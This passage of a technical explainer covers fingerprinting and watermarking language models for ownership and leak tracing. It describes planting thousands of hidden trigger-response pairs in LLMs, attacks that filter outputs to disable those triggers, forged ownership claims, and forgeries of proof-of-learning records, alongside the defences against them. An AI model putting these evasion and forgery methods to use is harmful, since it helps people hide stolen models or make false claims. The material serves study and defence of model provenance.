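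Ordinary fine-tuning can erase these triggers. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports a test with French conversations in which no triggers survived in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model or a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. In Llama 3.1 8B, 40% survived.

A deliberate attack works even better. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) imagine a dishonest company that has a marked model's weights and offers the model as a service. The company knows how the owner's method works but not the secret triggers, and it has no other model of equal quality. By filtering the model's answers, the researchers disabled every Instructional Fingerprinting trigger, and accuracy on four benchmarks fell by less than 5%.

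### Thousands of triggers

An owner who tests a suspect model has to send it a trigger, which the company running the model may then recognise and block. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues therefore assume that each trigger works only once. This is one reason to plant thousands of triggers, but earlier methods damaged the model after a few hundred.

Their triggers are ordinary English sentence openings, 16 tokens long, which look like normal user input. Each answer is a single token. Choosing answers completely at random would force the model to learn thousands of absurd continuations, so the researchers use tokens that are unlikely but still plausible under the model's own probabilities. They rank the possible next tokens by probability, skip the top tokens that together account for 80%, and choose randomly from the next three. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03 and so on, the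 first two add up to 0.8, and the answer is the third, fourth or fifth token. One trigger is about how people often overlook project documentation. It ends with "until the", and the planted answer is "final".

The owner then fine-tunes the model on these pairs, with two safeguards. The original model writes a quarter of the training text, and after every step the owner replaces the weights with a weighted average of the new weights (25%) and the original ones (75%). The table shows what each part contributes when the owner plants 1,024 triggers in Llama 3.1 8B, with scores averaged over six benchmarks.

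| Planted answers | Safeguards | Benchmark score | Triggers that survive fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | no | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random tokens | yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Unlikely but plausible tokens | no | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Unlikely but plausible tokens | yes | 61.1 | 77% |

The safeguards protect the model's abilities but weaken the triggers. Plausible answers help preserve the abilities and strengthen the triggers, probably because they require smaller changes to the weights. With this method the researchers planted 24,576 triggers without a significant drop in the score. When they planted 8,192, more than 60% survived fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions. As the number of triggers grows, a smaller share survives, but the total number of survivors keeps rising.

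The random choice among three tokens also limits false positives. An independent model has at most a one-in-three chance of giving the planted answer. If the owner tests $M$ triggers and requires $m$ matches, the false positive rate is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2}{M}\Big(m-\frac{M}{3}\Big)^2\right).$$

With 100 triggers and 60 matches, the limit is about $7\times10^{-7}$, so losing 40% of the triggers doesn't matter much as long as the owner has enough left to test.

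Merging weakens the watermark gradually. In an equal average of the marked model and Meta's instruction-tuned version, 61% of the triggers still worked. When the marked model contributed only 20%, about 10% did. An added system prompt lowered detection from 99% to 55%, but training on the triggers with a variety of system prompts brought it back to 98.5%. Simulating a round of fine-tuning while planting the triggers raised survival from 97.1% to 99.3% in a test without the safeguards.

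None of this stops a company that filters its model's answers. Nasery, Contente and colleagues disabled all 16 triggers they had planted with this method, again with less than a 5% loss of accuracy. Anshul Nasery is also the first author of the paper that introduced the method. The attack exploits the model's unusual confidence in its planted answers, which adding triggers doesn't remove.

### Watermarks without fixed answers

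*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* replaces fixed answers with a watermark on one subject. The owner picks the subject, such as health, and trains the model to favour green-list tokens when it answers questions about it. The answers can otherwise vary. The watermark survived the French fine-tuning in all three models, as well as attempts to paraphrase the output.

This scheme was the hardest to attack of the ten that Nasery, Contente and colleagues tested. Their attack succeeded 65% of the time, and the model kept 92% of its accuracy. The attack worked that often because the preference for green tokens had spread to other subjects. When the marked model wrote from unrelated openings, about 35% of its texts showed the preference, with p-values below 0.01, so someone with the weights could learn part of the secret list of green tokens.

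The attack weakened the evidence but did not eliminate it. The median p-value for a single answer rose from about $10^{-11}$ to 0.05. An owner who collected ten answers with p-values of 0.05 could combine them by Fisher's method into a p-value of about $7\times10^{-6}$, if the answers were independent. But by asking many questions on one subject, the owner might reveal which subject they had chosen, and the company could then block questions about it.

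Across all ten schemes, the study reports an attack success rate of 100% for eight, 94% for EditMF and 65% for the subject-based watermark. EditMF plants facts about invented novels, which the owner can ask about in many different ways. The detailed results are less uniform. The attack on EditMF disabled about 95% of the triggers in a Qwen model but only about 70% in a Llama model. FPEdit plants short phrases by editing the weights directly. On the more demanding test, the attack on it had a success rate of about 90% and reduced the model's accuracy by up to 10%.

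Nasery, Contente and colleagues make four recommendations for designers. Triggers should look like normal questions, planted answers should not stand out in the model's probabilities, the check should not depend on exact wording, and finding one mark should not help anyone find the others. Their experiments covered chat models, not ones that reason at length or use tools. The attacks also operated on the questions and answers passing through the service and left the stolen weights unchanged, so an ordinary weight comparison would still expose the copy if the owner ever gained access to the files.

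### A separate mark for each recipient

Uchida and colleagues suggested giving each recipient an individually marked copy so that the owner could trace a leak. Most methods require a separate round of fine-tuning for each copy. In *Prompt2Fingerprint*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead train a second network to produce the marks. The owner describes a mark in words, as a secret message and the reply it should get. The second network converts the description into a LoRA adapter in a single pass, and the owner adds the adapter to the model's weights.

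Chen and colleagues trained this network on 1,988 descriptions. For each one, they added the adapter the network produced to the frozen language model, measured how well the model gave the secret reply, and adjusted only the network. They also included ordinary instructions so the model would keep behaving normally without the secret message. Training took 25 to 120 hours on one graphics card, depending on the size of the language model.

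They then tried 300 new descriptions on each of 15 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and reported success rates between 96% and 100%. For each mark, they collected 100 answers with the secret message and 100 without it, and counted the mark as successful if the first set was significantly more similar to the intended reply. A mark could therefore succeed without the model giving the right reply. With that many answers, a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations is enough. An owner trying to tell 50 customers apart would want exact replies, or at least a much larger difference.

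The effect on performance also looks better in the average scores than in the individual ones. The average over three benchmarks rose for 13 of the 15 models. Much of that gain came from one reading test, where some scores rose by about 20 points, perhaps because the ordinary instructions taught the models to follow the test's format. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, 14 of the 15 models scored lower than before, by up to 5.5 points.

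The marks survived ordinary changes well. At least 94% still worked after the researchers rounded the weights to 8 bits. They also fine-tuned ten successfully marked copies of each model on new instructions, and 146 of the 150 copies kept their marks. But the secret messages are jumbles of characters from several alphabets, the sort of unnatural input that a simple filter can catch. When Nasery, Contente and colleagues tested such a filter on three schemes, it disabled every trigger with almost no loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues didn't test merged copies, customers who work together, or whether one customer's copy might respond to another's message.

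### Tracing a leak among 50 customers

Suppose a developer licenses an 8-billion-parameter model to 50 companies and gives each one the weights. If a copy appears on a download site or behind someone else's chatbot, the developer wants to identify which company it came from. Some companies might combine their copies to hide the source.

The simplest way to make leaked files traceable is to add different secret noise to the weights of each customer's copy, using the kind of noise GaussMark uses. Block and colleagues didn't test the noise for this purpose, but the calculation is straightforward. The developer subtracts the original weights from the leaked ones and computes the cosine between the difference and each of the 50 noise vectors. A feed-forward matrix with 4,096 columns and 14,336 rows has about 59 million entries, so the cosine with an innocent customer's noise has a standard deviation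 of about 0.00013. If the thief's retraining moved the matrix 100 times as far as the noise did, at right angles to it, the cosine with the guilty customer's noise would still be about 0.01, or 77 standard deviations. If the noise were 1% of the matrix's length, retraining of this size would be about as drastic as CodeLlama's.

Colluding customers gain little by averaging their copies. If three of them do it, the result contains a third of each one's noise. Before any retraining, the cosine between this combined noise and each customer's own is $1/\sqrt3$, or about 0.58, so the developer would identify all three. The developer must keep the unmarked weights secret, since a customer who had them could replace the marked matrix with the original. If the thief has also reordered the model, the developer needs to undo that before computing the cosine.

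When a leaked copy can be reached only through a chatbot, detecting its watermark requires triggers. Giving each customer's copy a different set of triggers would identify a single leaker, but this fails if two customers cooperate. They can send each question to both copies and refuse to answer when the copies disagree, which happens on every trigger.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues solve this by letting the sets overlap at random. The developer prepares $M$ triggers and independently puts each one into each customer's copy with probability $p$. For each trigger that works on a suspect model, the developer gives a point to every customer whose copy contains it. The highest score identifies a leaker. For example, suppose customers A, B and C all have trigger 1, only A and B have trigger 2, only A and C have trigger 3, and only B and C have trigger 4. If A and B collude, their copies share only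 triggers 1 and 2, which give A and B two points each and C one.

The method assumes that colluders give the planted answer whenever all their copies agree on it. With $K$ colluders, about $Mp^K$ triggers are in every copy. Each colluder scores a point for all of these, while an innocent customer has only a fraction $p$ of them. The researchers set $p=1/(2K)$ and prove that the developer will identify at least one colluder with probability $1-\delta$. For $N$ customers and two or more colluders, the constants in their proof give

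$$M=4K(2K)^K\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

With 50 customers and a 99% guarantee, the numbers are as follows. The first row uses a slightly stricter condition from the same proof.

| Colluders | Chance that a copy gets a trigger | Triggers in total | Triggers per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 85 | 42 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1,180 | 295 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 23,900 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 604,000 | 75,000 |

The researchers planted up to 24,576 triggers in one model, which is enough to protect against three colluders but not to guarantee protection against four. The proof also requires more triggers than were needed in simulations. With 2,048 simulated customers and three colluders, detection was almost perfect once there were more than 2,048 triggers in total, or about 500 per copy.

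The developer should plant the 4,000 anyway, because fine-tuning will destroy some of the triggers. Suppose each of three colluders fine-tunes its copy and keeps a random 70% of its triggers. Of the roughly 110 triggers that all three copies shared, about 38 would still work in all of them, so each colluder would score about 38 and an innocent customer about six. The colluders could spread the blame by also answering triggers that only one of them has, but under the best strategy in the proof they would still score about 51 each, compared with 13 for an innocent customer.

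Planting these triggers takes 50 rounds of fine-tuning, one for each customer. Prompt2Fingerprint would save most of that work, but the saving is modest with only 50 customers, and its marks have no comparable protection against collusion. Testing a suspect model on the whole list would take under seven hours at one question per second. The developer should start with a random part of the list, since the company running the chatbot may block any trigger it has seen.

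If that company filters its answers, the triggers may all fail, which would also void the guarantee against collusion. The developer can then collect ordinary answers from the chatbot and run GaussMark's test on them. The test can use the same gradient for all 50 noise vectors, and multiplying the smallest p-value by 50 corrects for the number of customers. If three customers had averaged their copies, each customer's signal would be a third as strong, and the developer would need roughly nine times as much text.

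## Proving ownership when claims can be forged

A trigger is evidence of ownership only if the owner planted it. Every large model gives strange answers to some inputs, so a dishonest claimant can search a rival's model for such inputs and claim to have planted them as triggers. A judge could not tell this demonstration from an honest owner's. Honest owners therefore need to prove that they chose their triggers before the suspect model existed, or produce training records that nobody else could have made.

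### Watermarks forged from a finished model

Fan, Ng and Chan (2019) describe the ambiguity attack in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*. A forger derives a second watermark from a finished model, so a detector finds both the owner's mark and the forger's.

They first attacked Uchida and colleagues' method, in which the owner trains the weights so that the signs of weighted sums, computed with a secret matrix, give the chosen bits. A forger can instead construct a matrix that gives the bits they want from the existing weights. If a random row of the matrix gives the wrong bit, reversing the sign of every entry in that row gives the right one. With the weights (0.2, 0.3) from the earlier example, changing the row (0.5, −1) to (−0.5, 1) changes the sum from −0.2 to 0.2 and the bit from 0 to 1.

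Fan and colleagues used an optimisation algorithm instead and forged a 256-bit message in 50 seconds, about 2.5% of the time it took to train the model. The detector read every bit correctly, even after they fine-tuned the model on other images.

Fan and colleagues forged trigger images in 100 seconds by adding faint noise to randomly chosen pictures, giving each picture a random label, and adjusting the noise until the classifier produced that label. The classifier produced the assigned label for every forged picture and every real trigger. After it was fine-tuned on another image collection, 27.8% of the forged triggers still worked, compared with 25.0% of the real ones.

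One proposed defense against forged ownership claims makes the model's accuracy depend on a secret "passport", a set of values that the owner feeds into certain layers. A forged passport was supposed to ruin that accuracy. *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (2023) reports finding substitute passports that kept the model accurate, using less than 10% of the training data.

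Fingerprints have a similar problem, because anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can show that a suspect's weights match it. *iSeal* (2025) ties the mark to a person by generating it with a separate network and a private key during training. It also lets the judge choose the test questions. A thief could add another mark to a stolen copy, but the owner's original wouldn't contain it. In tests on four language models, the original mark remained detectable after the researchers added five new ones.

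### False claims with a genuine date

Requiring claimants to register their triggers in advance stops them from deriving triggers from a rival's finished model. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found a way around this too, using adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model answer wrongly. The same altered input often fools several models trained by different people for the same task.

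A dishonest claimant trains a few image classifiers, alters 100 pictures until all of them mislabel the pictures, and registers the pictures and their wrong labels with a date. When a rival later releases a model for the same task, it also mislabels many of the pictures. The claimant then accuses the rival of theft, presenting the pictures as triggers that predate the rival's model.

Liu and colleagues tested this on six ownership schemes. Five count how many triggers produce the registered label. Some let the claimant register whichever wrong label the altered picture produces, while others fix the label first. The table gives results for suspect models whose architecture and training data differ from those of the claimant's model.

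| Suspect model | Triggers that worked, any wrong label | Triggers that worked, preset wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image classifier | 94.3% | 69.3% |
| ImageNet classifier with ten classes | 72.6% | 87.6% |
| Amazon's Rekognition face analysis service | 68.4% | 68.0% |

A judge using a threshold midway between the scores of stolen and independent models would have accepted every one of these false claims. That threshold ranged from 3% to 65% across the five schemes. Raising it to the lowest score of a known stolen copy blocked some of the claims, but would also help real thieves escape.

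The attack takes little compute. Making the pictures took between 9 and 19 minutes on one graphics card, plus the time to train two to ten extra models. The attack can also work when the claimant's model is worse than the rival's. On CIFAR-10, a claimant with a 75% accurate model could claim ownership of one with 86.3% accuracy.

The most practical defense against forged claims is for the judge to test the triggers on several models the judge has trained independently. If those models also appear stolen, the judge rejects the claim. Liu and colleagues warn that a claimant could file many claims to learn about the judge's models, so the judge should limit the number of claims or charge for each one. The judge could also generate the triggers, but an owner who wanted to plant them in a model would then have to involve the judge before every release.

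Suspects can partly protect themselves by training on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this cut the share of false triggers that worked from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. The 32.5% was still above one scheme's midway threshold of 29%.

All these experiments used image models, and the attack requires data similar to the rival's. Language models have a similar problem, as Zhang and Zheng showed with an artificial match between Qwen and Llama 2.

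### Chain & Hash

Russinovich and colleagues designed Chain & Hash so that claimants cannot choose the answers to their own trigger questions. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 possible answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". To find the answer to question 4, the owner joins question 4, all ten questions and the answer list, and runs the result through the hash function SHA-256. The last byte of the hash, a number from 0 to 255, gives the answer's position in the list. The owner does the same for the other questions and then fine-tunes the model to give these answers.

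Changing a single letter in any question redraws all ten answers. Suppose a forger finds ten questions that a rival's model already answers with phrases from the list. The hash function would have to assign exactly those phrases, and the chance of that is

$$\left(\frac{1}{256}\right)^{10} = 2^{-80} \approx 8\times10^{-25}.$$

Russinovich and colleagues accept a claim if at least two of the ten answers match, because later changes to the model can destroy some triggers. If each answer had a 1 in 256 chance of matching, an unmarked model would pass with probability 0.00067. They give a lower figure, 0.0000448, because a model can say many things that aren't on the list. They calculated it using a match rate of one in a thousand, which is higher than the rates they measured on unmarked models.

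Both figures apply to a single list of questions fixed in advance, but a forger can try many lists. Suppose the forger has nine questions that the rival's model answers with phrases from the list of possible answers, and uses a tenth only as filler. Each change to the filler redraws the assigned answers without changing the rival model's answers to the other nine. Two or more of the nine would match after about 1,900 attempts on average, which an ordinary computer can make in under a second. Matching all ten would take about $10^{24}$ attempts. The two-match rule is therefore safe only if the claimant can prove that the list of questions is older than the suspect model.

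The triggers last well. After fine-tuning, four language models gave the chosen answers with an average probability of 94% to 100%. Russinovich and colleagues also tested seven system prompts, including instructions to talk like a pirate or discuss only the weather. These could erase the triggers completely unless the owner had trained the model with a variety of system prompts. With that training, questions made of random tokens kept a strength above 99%, and natural questions averaged 83%.

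The results after further fine-tuning were less consistent. The table shows how many attempts an owner would need for a 99% chance of getting two different correct answers, under the least favourable system prompt.

| Model and further training | Random-token questions | Natural questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, general instructions | 2 | 270 |
| Llama 3 8B, general instructions, then medical conversations | 6 | 35 |
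| Llama 3 8B Instruct, medical conversations | 25 | 2 |

Natural questions did better than random-token questions in the instruction-tuned model, although the paper calls random-token questions more robust. Rounding the weights to 8 bits made little difference. Rewording every question before it reached the model lowered the triggers' strength from 99% to 79%. Rewording every answer left two of the ten triggers working, the minimum needed to claim ownership.

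*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) independently tested Chain & Hash on three smaller models, using a reconstructed answer list because the public release was incomplete. The marked models gave seven, eight and nine of the ten correct answers, and the unmarked models gave none. A hostile operator can still block the method. Nasery and colleagues suppressed 95% of its triggers while reducing the model's performance by less than 6%.

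### Proving who came first

A thief can use the same method to plant triggers in a stolen copy. Suppose a developer publishes a model, a first company fine-tunes it and adds its own triggers, and a second company fine-tunes that version. Both the developer and the first company can find their triggers in the newest model. Russinovich and colleagues settle the dispute by testing the earliest public version, which is the developer's. The first company's triggers don't work in it, even though the developer's triggers work in the first company's model.

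Establishing which model came first is simple if every version is public and has a reliable date. An owner who keeps a model private needs a dated commitment instead. The owner computes a hash of the model's files, the questions, the answer list and the owner's name, and deposits it with a neutral registry or on a public ledger. The hash commits the owner to those contents without revealing them. In a dispute, the owner gives the originals to the judge, who recomputes the hash and compares it with the registered one.

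Registration stops a forger from searching for a convenient list of questions, because the forger can't collect answers from a model that doesn't exist yet. Without a registered date, the forger can also tune the triggers to the rival's model alone, and testing them on the judge's independent models would not expose the forgery. But in 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a registered timestamp.

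A registered date proves that someone had the files by that day, not that they trained the model. A thief who registers a stolen model before its owner does will have the earlier date, so owners should register before they share the weights with anyone. For fingerprints, owners need only register the model and their name, and the judge can create the test questions if a dispute arises. This means less work for the many owners who will never make a claim.

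### The training run as proof

The person who trained a model should be able to show how its weights developed from a random start. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a procedure. During training, the developer saves the weights every $k$ steps, along with the settings, the order of the training data, and hashes of that data. The developer encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a date.

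To check the record, the verifier first tests whether the starting weights look like random draws from the distribution the developer named. The verifier then finds the few largest changes between saved checkpoints in each pass through the data and reruns the training steps that supposedly produced them. Each result must come within a tolerance $\delta$ of the next checkpoint, rather than match it exactly, because graphics cards introduce small numerical differences.

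Without the test of the starting weights, someone could train a stolen model for a few more steps, record those steps honestly, and claim that the stolen weights were an extraordinarily lucky random start. A developer who did begin from another model must also supply that model's training record, so that the records lead back to a random start.

Saving checkpoints of large models takes a lot of storage. A model with 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 1,000 checkpoints take 14 terabytes. Restarting the Adam algorithm also requires its running averages, which usually take more space than the weights.

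Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training the model. Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, reported a forgery that took much less, using specially altered training data to make false checkpoints pass. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack worked only with widely spaced checkpoints and a loose tolerance, settings the verifier should control. They then produced simpler attacks without this limitation.

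In one forgery, the forger draws a straight line from random starting weights to the stolen weights, saves closely spaced points on it as checkpoints, and claims to have trained with a learning rate of almost zero. Suppose a weight changes by 0.001 between two false checkpoints and the verifier tolerates differences of up to 0.01. When the verifier repeats the training steps with the tiny learning rate, the weight hardly moves. The result differs from the next checkpoint by about 0.001, so the verifier accepts it. This forgery takes almost no computation and passes even if the verifier checks every step.

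The other attack exploits the rule of checking only the largest changes. In each pass through the data, the forger performs a few real training steps with a high learning rate and fabricates the rest. In experiments where the verifier checked the five largest changes per pass, it always picked the five real ones.

Fang and colleagues stopped every known attack by making the tolerance depend on the size of the change. The difference between the claimed change $g$ and the repeated change $g'$ has to satisfy

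$$\lVert g-g'\rVert < \min(\lVert g\rVert,\lVert g'\rVert).$$

In the straight-line forgery, $g$ is 0.001 and $g'$ is almost zero, so their difference is far larger than $g'$, the smaller value, and the verifier rejects the forgery. The researchers couldn't prove that this rule would stop future attacks.

A forger would have more trouble producing a real training path that ends at someone else's weights. Fang and colleagues repeatedly trained a small image classifier with the same data and settings but different random choices. The finished models' weights were about 71 apart on average, farther than their distance of about 55 from zero. The researchers also looked for training images that would move a new model closer to a stolen one and found none. Rearranging the training data therefore seems unlikely to work, but it is not known whether an easier method exists.

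Even a perfect training record covers only the owner's exact weights, so Liu and colleagues object that it doesn't prove ownership of a stolen copy with small changes. The owner can fill this gap by using the record to show who made the original and a weight comparison to show that the suspect model shares the original's weights.

### Committing to the run in advance

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) set the harder goal of proving what data a model was trained on, even if the developer can put as many resources into a forgery as into the original training. They require the developer to commit to a random seed before training. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so the developer can't later choose starting weights near the final ones or rearrange the data to reach them.

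They also found a cheap way to check every stretch of the run, using the same memory for recent text as the training-order test. For a text $d$ and checkpoint $W$, they measure

$$\mathcal M(d,W)=\text{average loss on held-out texts}-\text{loss on }d.$$

This number should jump between the checkpoints before and after the model trained on $d$. Held-out texts show how much it varies by chance. Any claimed texts that the developer skipped should behave like held-out texts, so about 10% of them should have jumps as small as the lowest tenth of held-out texts. If only 2% of all the claimed texts have jumps that small, the developer can have skipped at most about 20% of them.

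The pattern appeared in GPT-2 and Pythia models and was clearer in a larger Pythia model. The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the training computation, although the verifier sometimes also has to repeat suspicious stretches of training. Choi and colleagues don't claim that their methods are provably secure, and the verifier needs access to the developer's data and weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that developers initially hand over only hashes of their training records, and that a trusted computing cluster later check the records without showing the verifier the raw data.

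*SciCheck* (2026), a proposal from November, addresses the attack on predictable checks. At the end of each pass through the data, the developer combines the hashes of all its checkpoints into a single hash and publishes it on a public ledger. A random number generated after this commitment then determines which stretches of training the verifier will repeat. The developer keeps only those stretches, which saves storage. Language models often see most of their data only once, so their developers would need to commit more often than once per pass.

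If a fraction $f$ of the stretches is false, $m$ random checks will find at least one false stretch with probability about $1-(1-f)^m$. If half the record were false, ten checks would expose it 99.9% of the time. If only 5% were false, ten checks would find a false stretch 40% of the time, and raising that to 95% would take about 60 checks. Random checks are therefore very good at catching someone who never trained the model, but less good at catching someone who hid a short stretch of forbidden training.

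### What logs show about training from scratch

Most developers accused of copying haven't committed to anything in advance. They may still have logs and checkpoints, and these differ greatly in value.

A loss curve is the weakest evidence. A model with random weights spreads its predictions fairly evenly across its vocabulary, so its loss starts near the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size. Solar Open has a vocabulary of 196,000 tokens, which gives a starting loss of about 12.2. A fine-tuned copy normally starts much lower, so the high starting loss that Upstage showed in January 2026 is consistent with training from scratch. But anyone can make up the numbers in a loss curve. A copied model with a new, random embedding table would also start with a high loss, though the loss would probably fall much faster.

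An auditor can compare the first checkpoint with the alleged parent, using a test such as Zhu and colleagues', and follow the hidden units from each checkpoint to the next. The auditor can also rerun randomly chosen stretches of training and test whether each checkpoint shows the strongest memorization of the data used just before it was saved. A series of checkpoints that passes all these tests would be very strong evidence of training from scratch, especially if the developer had registered hashes of the checkpoints before the dispute.

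The random seed is useful even if the developer didn't register it earlier. If the developer's code and a short seed reproduce the first checkpoint exactly, and the code is an ordinary random initialization with no weights hidden in it, the developer can't have built that checkpoint from another model's weights. The auditor still has to check that training led from that checkpoint to the finished model, because someone who copied a model could generate a real random initialization and fake the later checkpoints.

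### Signatures and bills of materials

A digital signature is much easier to produce than a training record. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. The software hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and check the signature to detect any change to the files since signing. Publishers can sign with a private key or through Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an online identity and records it in a public log. The log entry can also serve as a dated commitment to the signed files.

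A signature shows who signed the files, but not where the weights came from. If IplanRIO had signed the first version of Rio, the signature would have been valid whether the model was original or a blend of two others. When the developers later said they had uploaded the wrong version, the signature would still have shown exactly which files they had released.

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a system, such as its datasets, software and base models. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can both record a model's ancestors. A company can search these lists for every product built on a faulty model, which would be very hard to do by comparing weights. But the publisher fills in the list and may leave out a parent, and signing the list doesn't make it accurate. An auditor can compare the model with any parent on the list, but has to search for one that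 was left out.

NVIDIA began signing the models in its own catalogue in 2025, but such records played no visible part in the main disputes of 2026. Rio's accusers compared weights, and Upstage defended itself with training logs and checkpoints. Many models on Hugging Face have no card that names a parent model, so a bill of materials generated from the card would leave the parent blank.

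## What a match establishes in licence disputes and misuse cases

Training records can show who made a model, and a comparison of weights can show that another model contains part of it. Neither shows that the second developer did anything wrong. Naver, for example, reused Qwen's vision encoder under a licence that allowed it, and the reuse became a problem only because Naver was competing in a contest. Whether a match amounts to a breach depends mostly on dates, contracts and public statements.

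### From shared weights to a breach

Suppose a developer tests a rival's model against their own and gets a p-value of $10^{-50}$. Both models could still come from a third, or the developer's own model could be the copy. Release dates and training records are usually better evidence than statistics of which model was built from the other.

The developer then has to find the licence that applied to the weights the rival used, since terms change within a model family. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences restrict developers from training other models on Llama's outputs, while the licences from Llama 3.1 onwards allow it with attribution. Moonshot replaced its Kimi K2 terms when it released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A match that identifies only the Llama family is therefore too vague to support a claim.

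Whether the rival breached the licence also depends on what it did with the weights. Many licence duties begin only when someone distributes a model or offers it to others, so a private experiment may trigger none of them. The rival may also have complied somewhere the accuser didn't look, such as a text file shipped with the weights or the "about" page of a website.

### Permissive and attribution licences

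A permissive licence lets people use, change and sell a work with few conditions. Under Apache 2.0, a common permissive licence, anyone who redistributes the work must pass on the licence, mark changed files and keep existing notices, but may rename the work and doesn't have to advertise its source.

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) has stricter terms. Upstage's Solar licence (2026) keeps Apache's terms and adds a section on AI models built with Solar.

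| | Apache 2.0 | Llama 3.2 | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a fine-tuned model | free choice | must begin with "Llama" | must begin with "Solar" |
| Public label | none | "Built with Llama" | "Built with Solar" |
| Offering the model only as an online service | no attribution duty | name and label required | name and label required |
| Very large companies | same terms | separate licence above 700 million monthly users | same terms |
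| Models trained only on the outputs | no specific rule | name must begin with "Llama" | same rules as for fine-tuned models, according to Upstage |

A company might fine-tune a model, call it Falcon Desk and sell access through a website. If the base model has an Apache licence, the company can do this without mentioning the base to customers. If the base is Llama 3.2, the company must display "Built with Llama" and begin the model's name with "Llama". A match between the two models' weights would therefore be evidence of a breach only in the Llama case. A claim to have trained Falcon Desk from scratch would be false in either case, but it would not by itself breach the Apache licence.

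For distillation, the last row of the table, Meta's licence expressly mentions "outputs or results", and Meta explains that a student model with no Llama weights needs the name but not the label. The Solar licence is less clear, because it applies to a derivative work that is a model "created, trained, fine-tuned, or otherwise improved" using Solar and never mentions outputs. Upstage includes distillation in the licence summary on Solar Open 2's model card, but a developer could argue that a student with its own weights isn't a derivative work. A weight comparison would not detect a breach of either rule.

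### Copyright, contract and trade secrets

Open-source licences are copyright licences, in which the owner permits copying that would otherwise infringe copyright, on certain conditions. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, a copyist doesn't need that permission, and breaking the conditions may have no consequence under copyright law. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), there is no settled precedent, but weights are less likely than source code to qualify for copyright, because copyright requires a human author. People write the code, but a training algorithm sets the weights. Someone who copies both might therefore infringe copyright only in the code.

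In a separate copyright dispute, writers and publishers argue that a model's weights contain copies of their works from the training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) concludes that the US Copyright Act doesn't settle whether weights count as copies of those works. A court could decide that they do without giving the model's developer any rights in the weights.

Meta's licence is also written as a contract. According to its text, anyone who uses or distributes any part of Llama 3.2 agrees to the terms, and if they breach them, Meta can end the agreement and they must delete the model. A weight match is evidence of use. But a contract binds only those who accepted it, and a developer who got the weights from an uploader after the licence had been removed could argue that they never saw the terms.

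Trade-secret law protects information its owner has kept confidential, so it is a poor fit for weights that anyone can download, but a better one for private weights and the material used to make them. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) describes a judgment of 25 December 2025 in which China's Supreme People's Court held five defendants jointly liable for misusing trade secrets in a visual-recognition system. The court protected the system's training code and labelled data. In another case, a court accepted that a particular combination of public models could be a trade secret, because the owner had tested thousands of algorithms to find it. Han Kun advises companies to keep records of model selection, parameter changes and test results before any dispute. A defendant who claims to have developed a model independently needs the same records.

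### A Chinese ruling based on a comparison of models

Chinese courts have also decided a case in which one company compared another's model with its own. In June 2020 Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, launched an effect that turned users' faces into comic characters. Seven weeks later a company called Yiruike released a similar effect. Douyin sued, claiming that Yiruike had copied the structure and parameters of Douyin's model.

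On 31 March 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment for Douyin against Yiruike. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025) reports that the court found the two companies' models highly identical in architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers, the main layers of many image networks. The court protected Douyin's model under unfair-competition law, not copyright law. It reasoned that Douyin had invested heavily in the model and gained a commercial advantage from it, which Yiruike took by using the model's structure and parameters directly.

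According to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*, the court considered how likely Yiruike was to have had access to Douyin's model and what evidence there was of independent development, as well as how closely the models matched. Together these made direct use "highly probable", and Yiruike had no adequate evidence to the contrary. The Supreme People's Court has since published the case as an example for other courts.

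By that standard, a developer in Upstage's position could answer a weak match with training logs and checkpoints, while an innocent developer who had kept no such records would struggle to rebut it. A judge can recognise two nearly identical sets of parameters without much statistics, but an AWM similarity of 38%, like the one for Qwen2.5-Coder and its parent, would require an expert to explain what unrelated models score and how often the method is wrong. Watermark triggers would require similar expert explanation. The Douyin case offers little guidance on how a court would weigh such evidence.

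### The legal position on distillation

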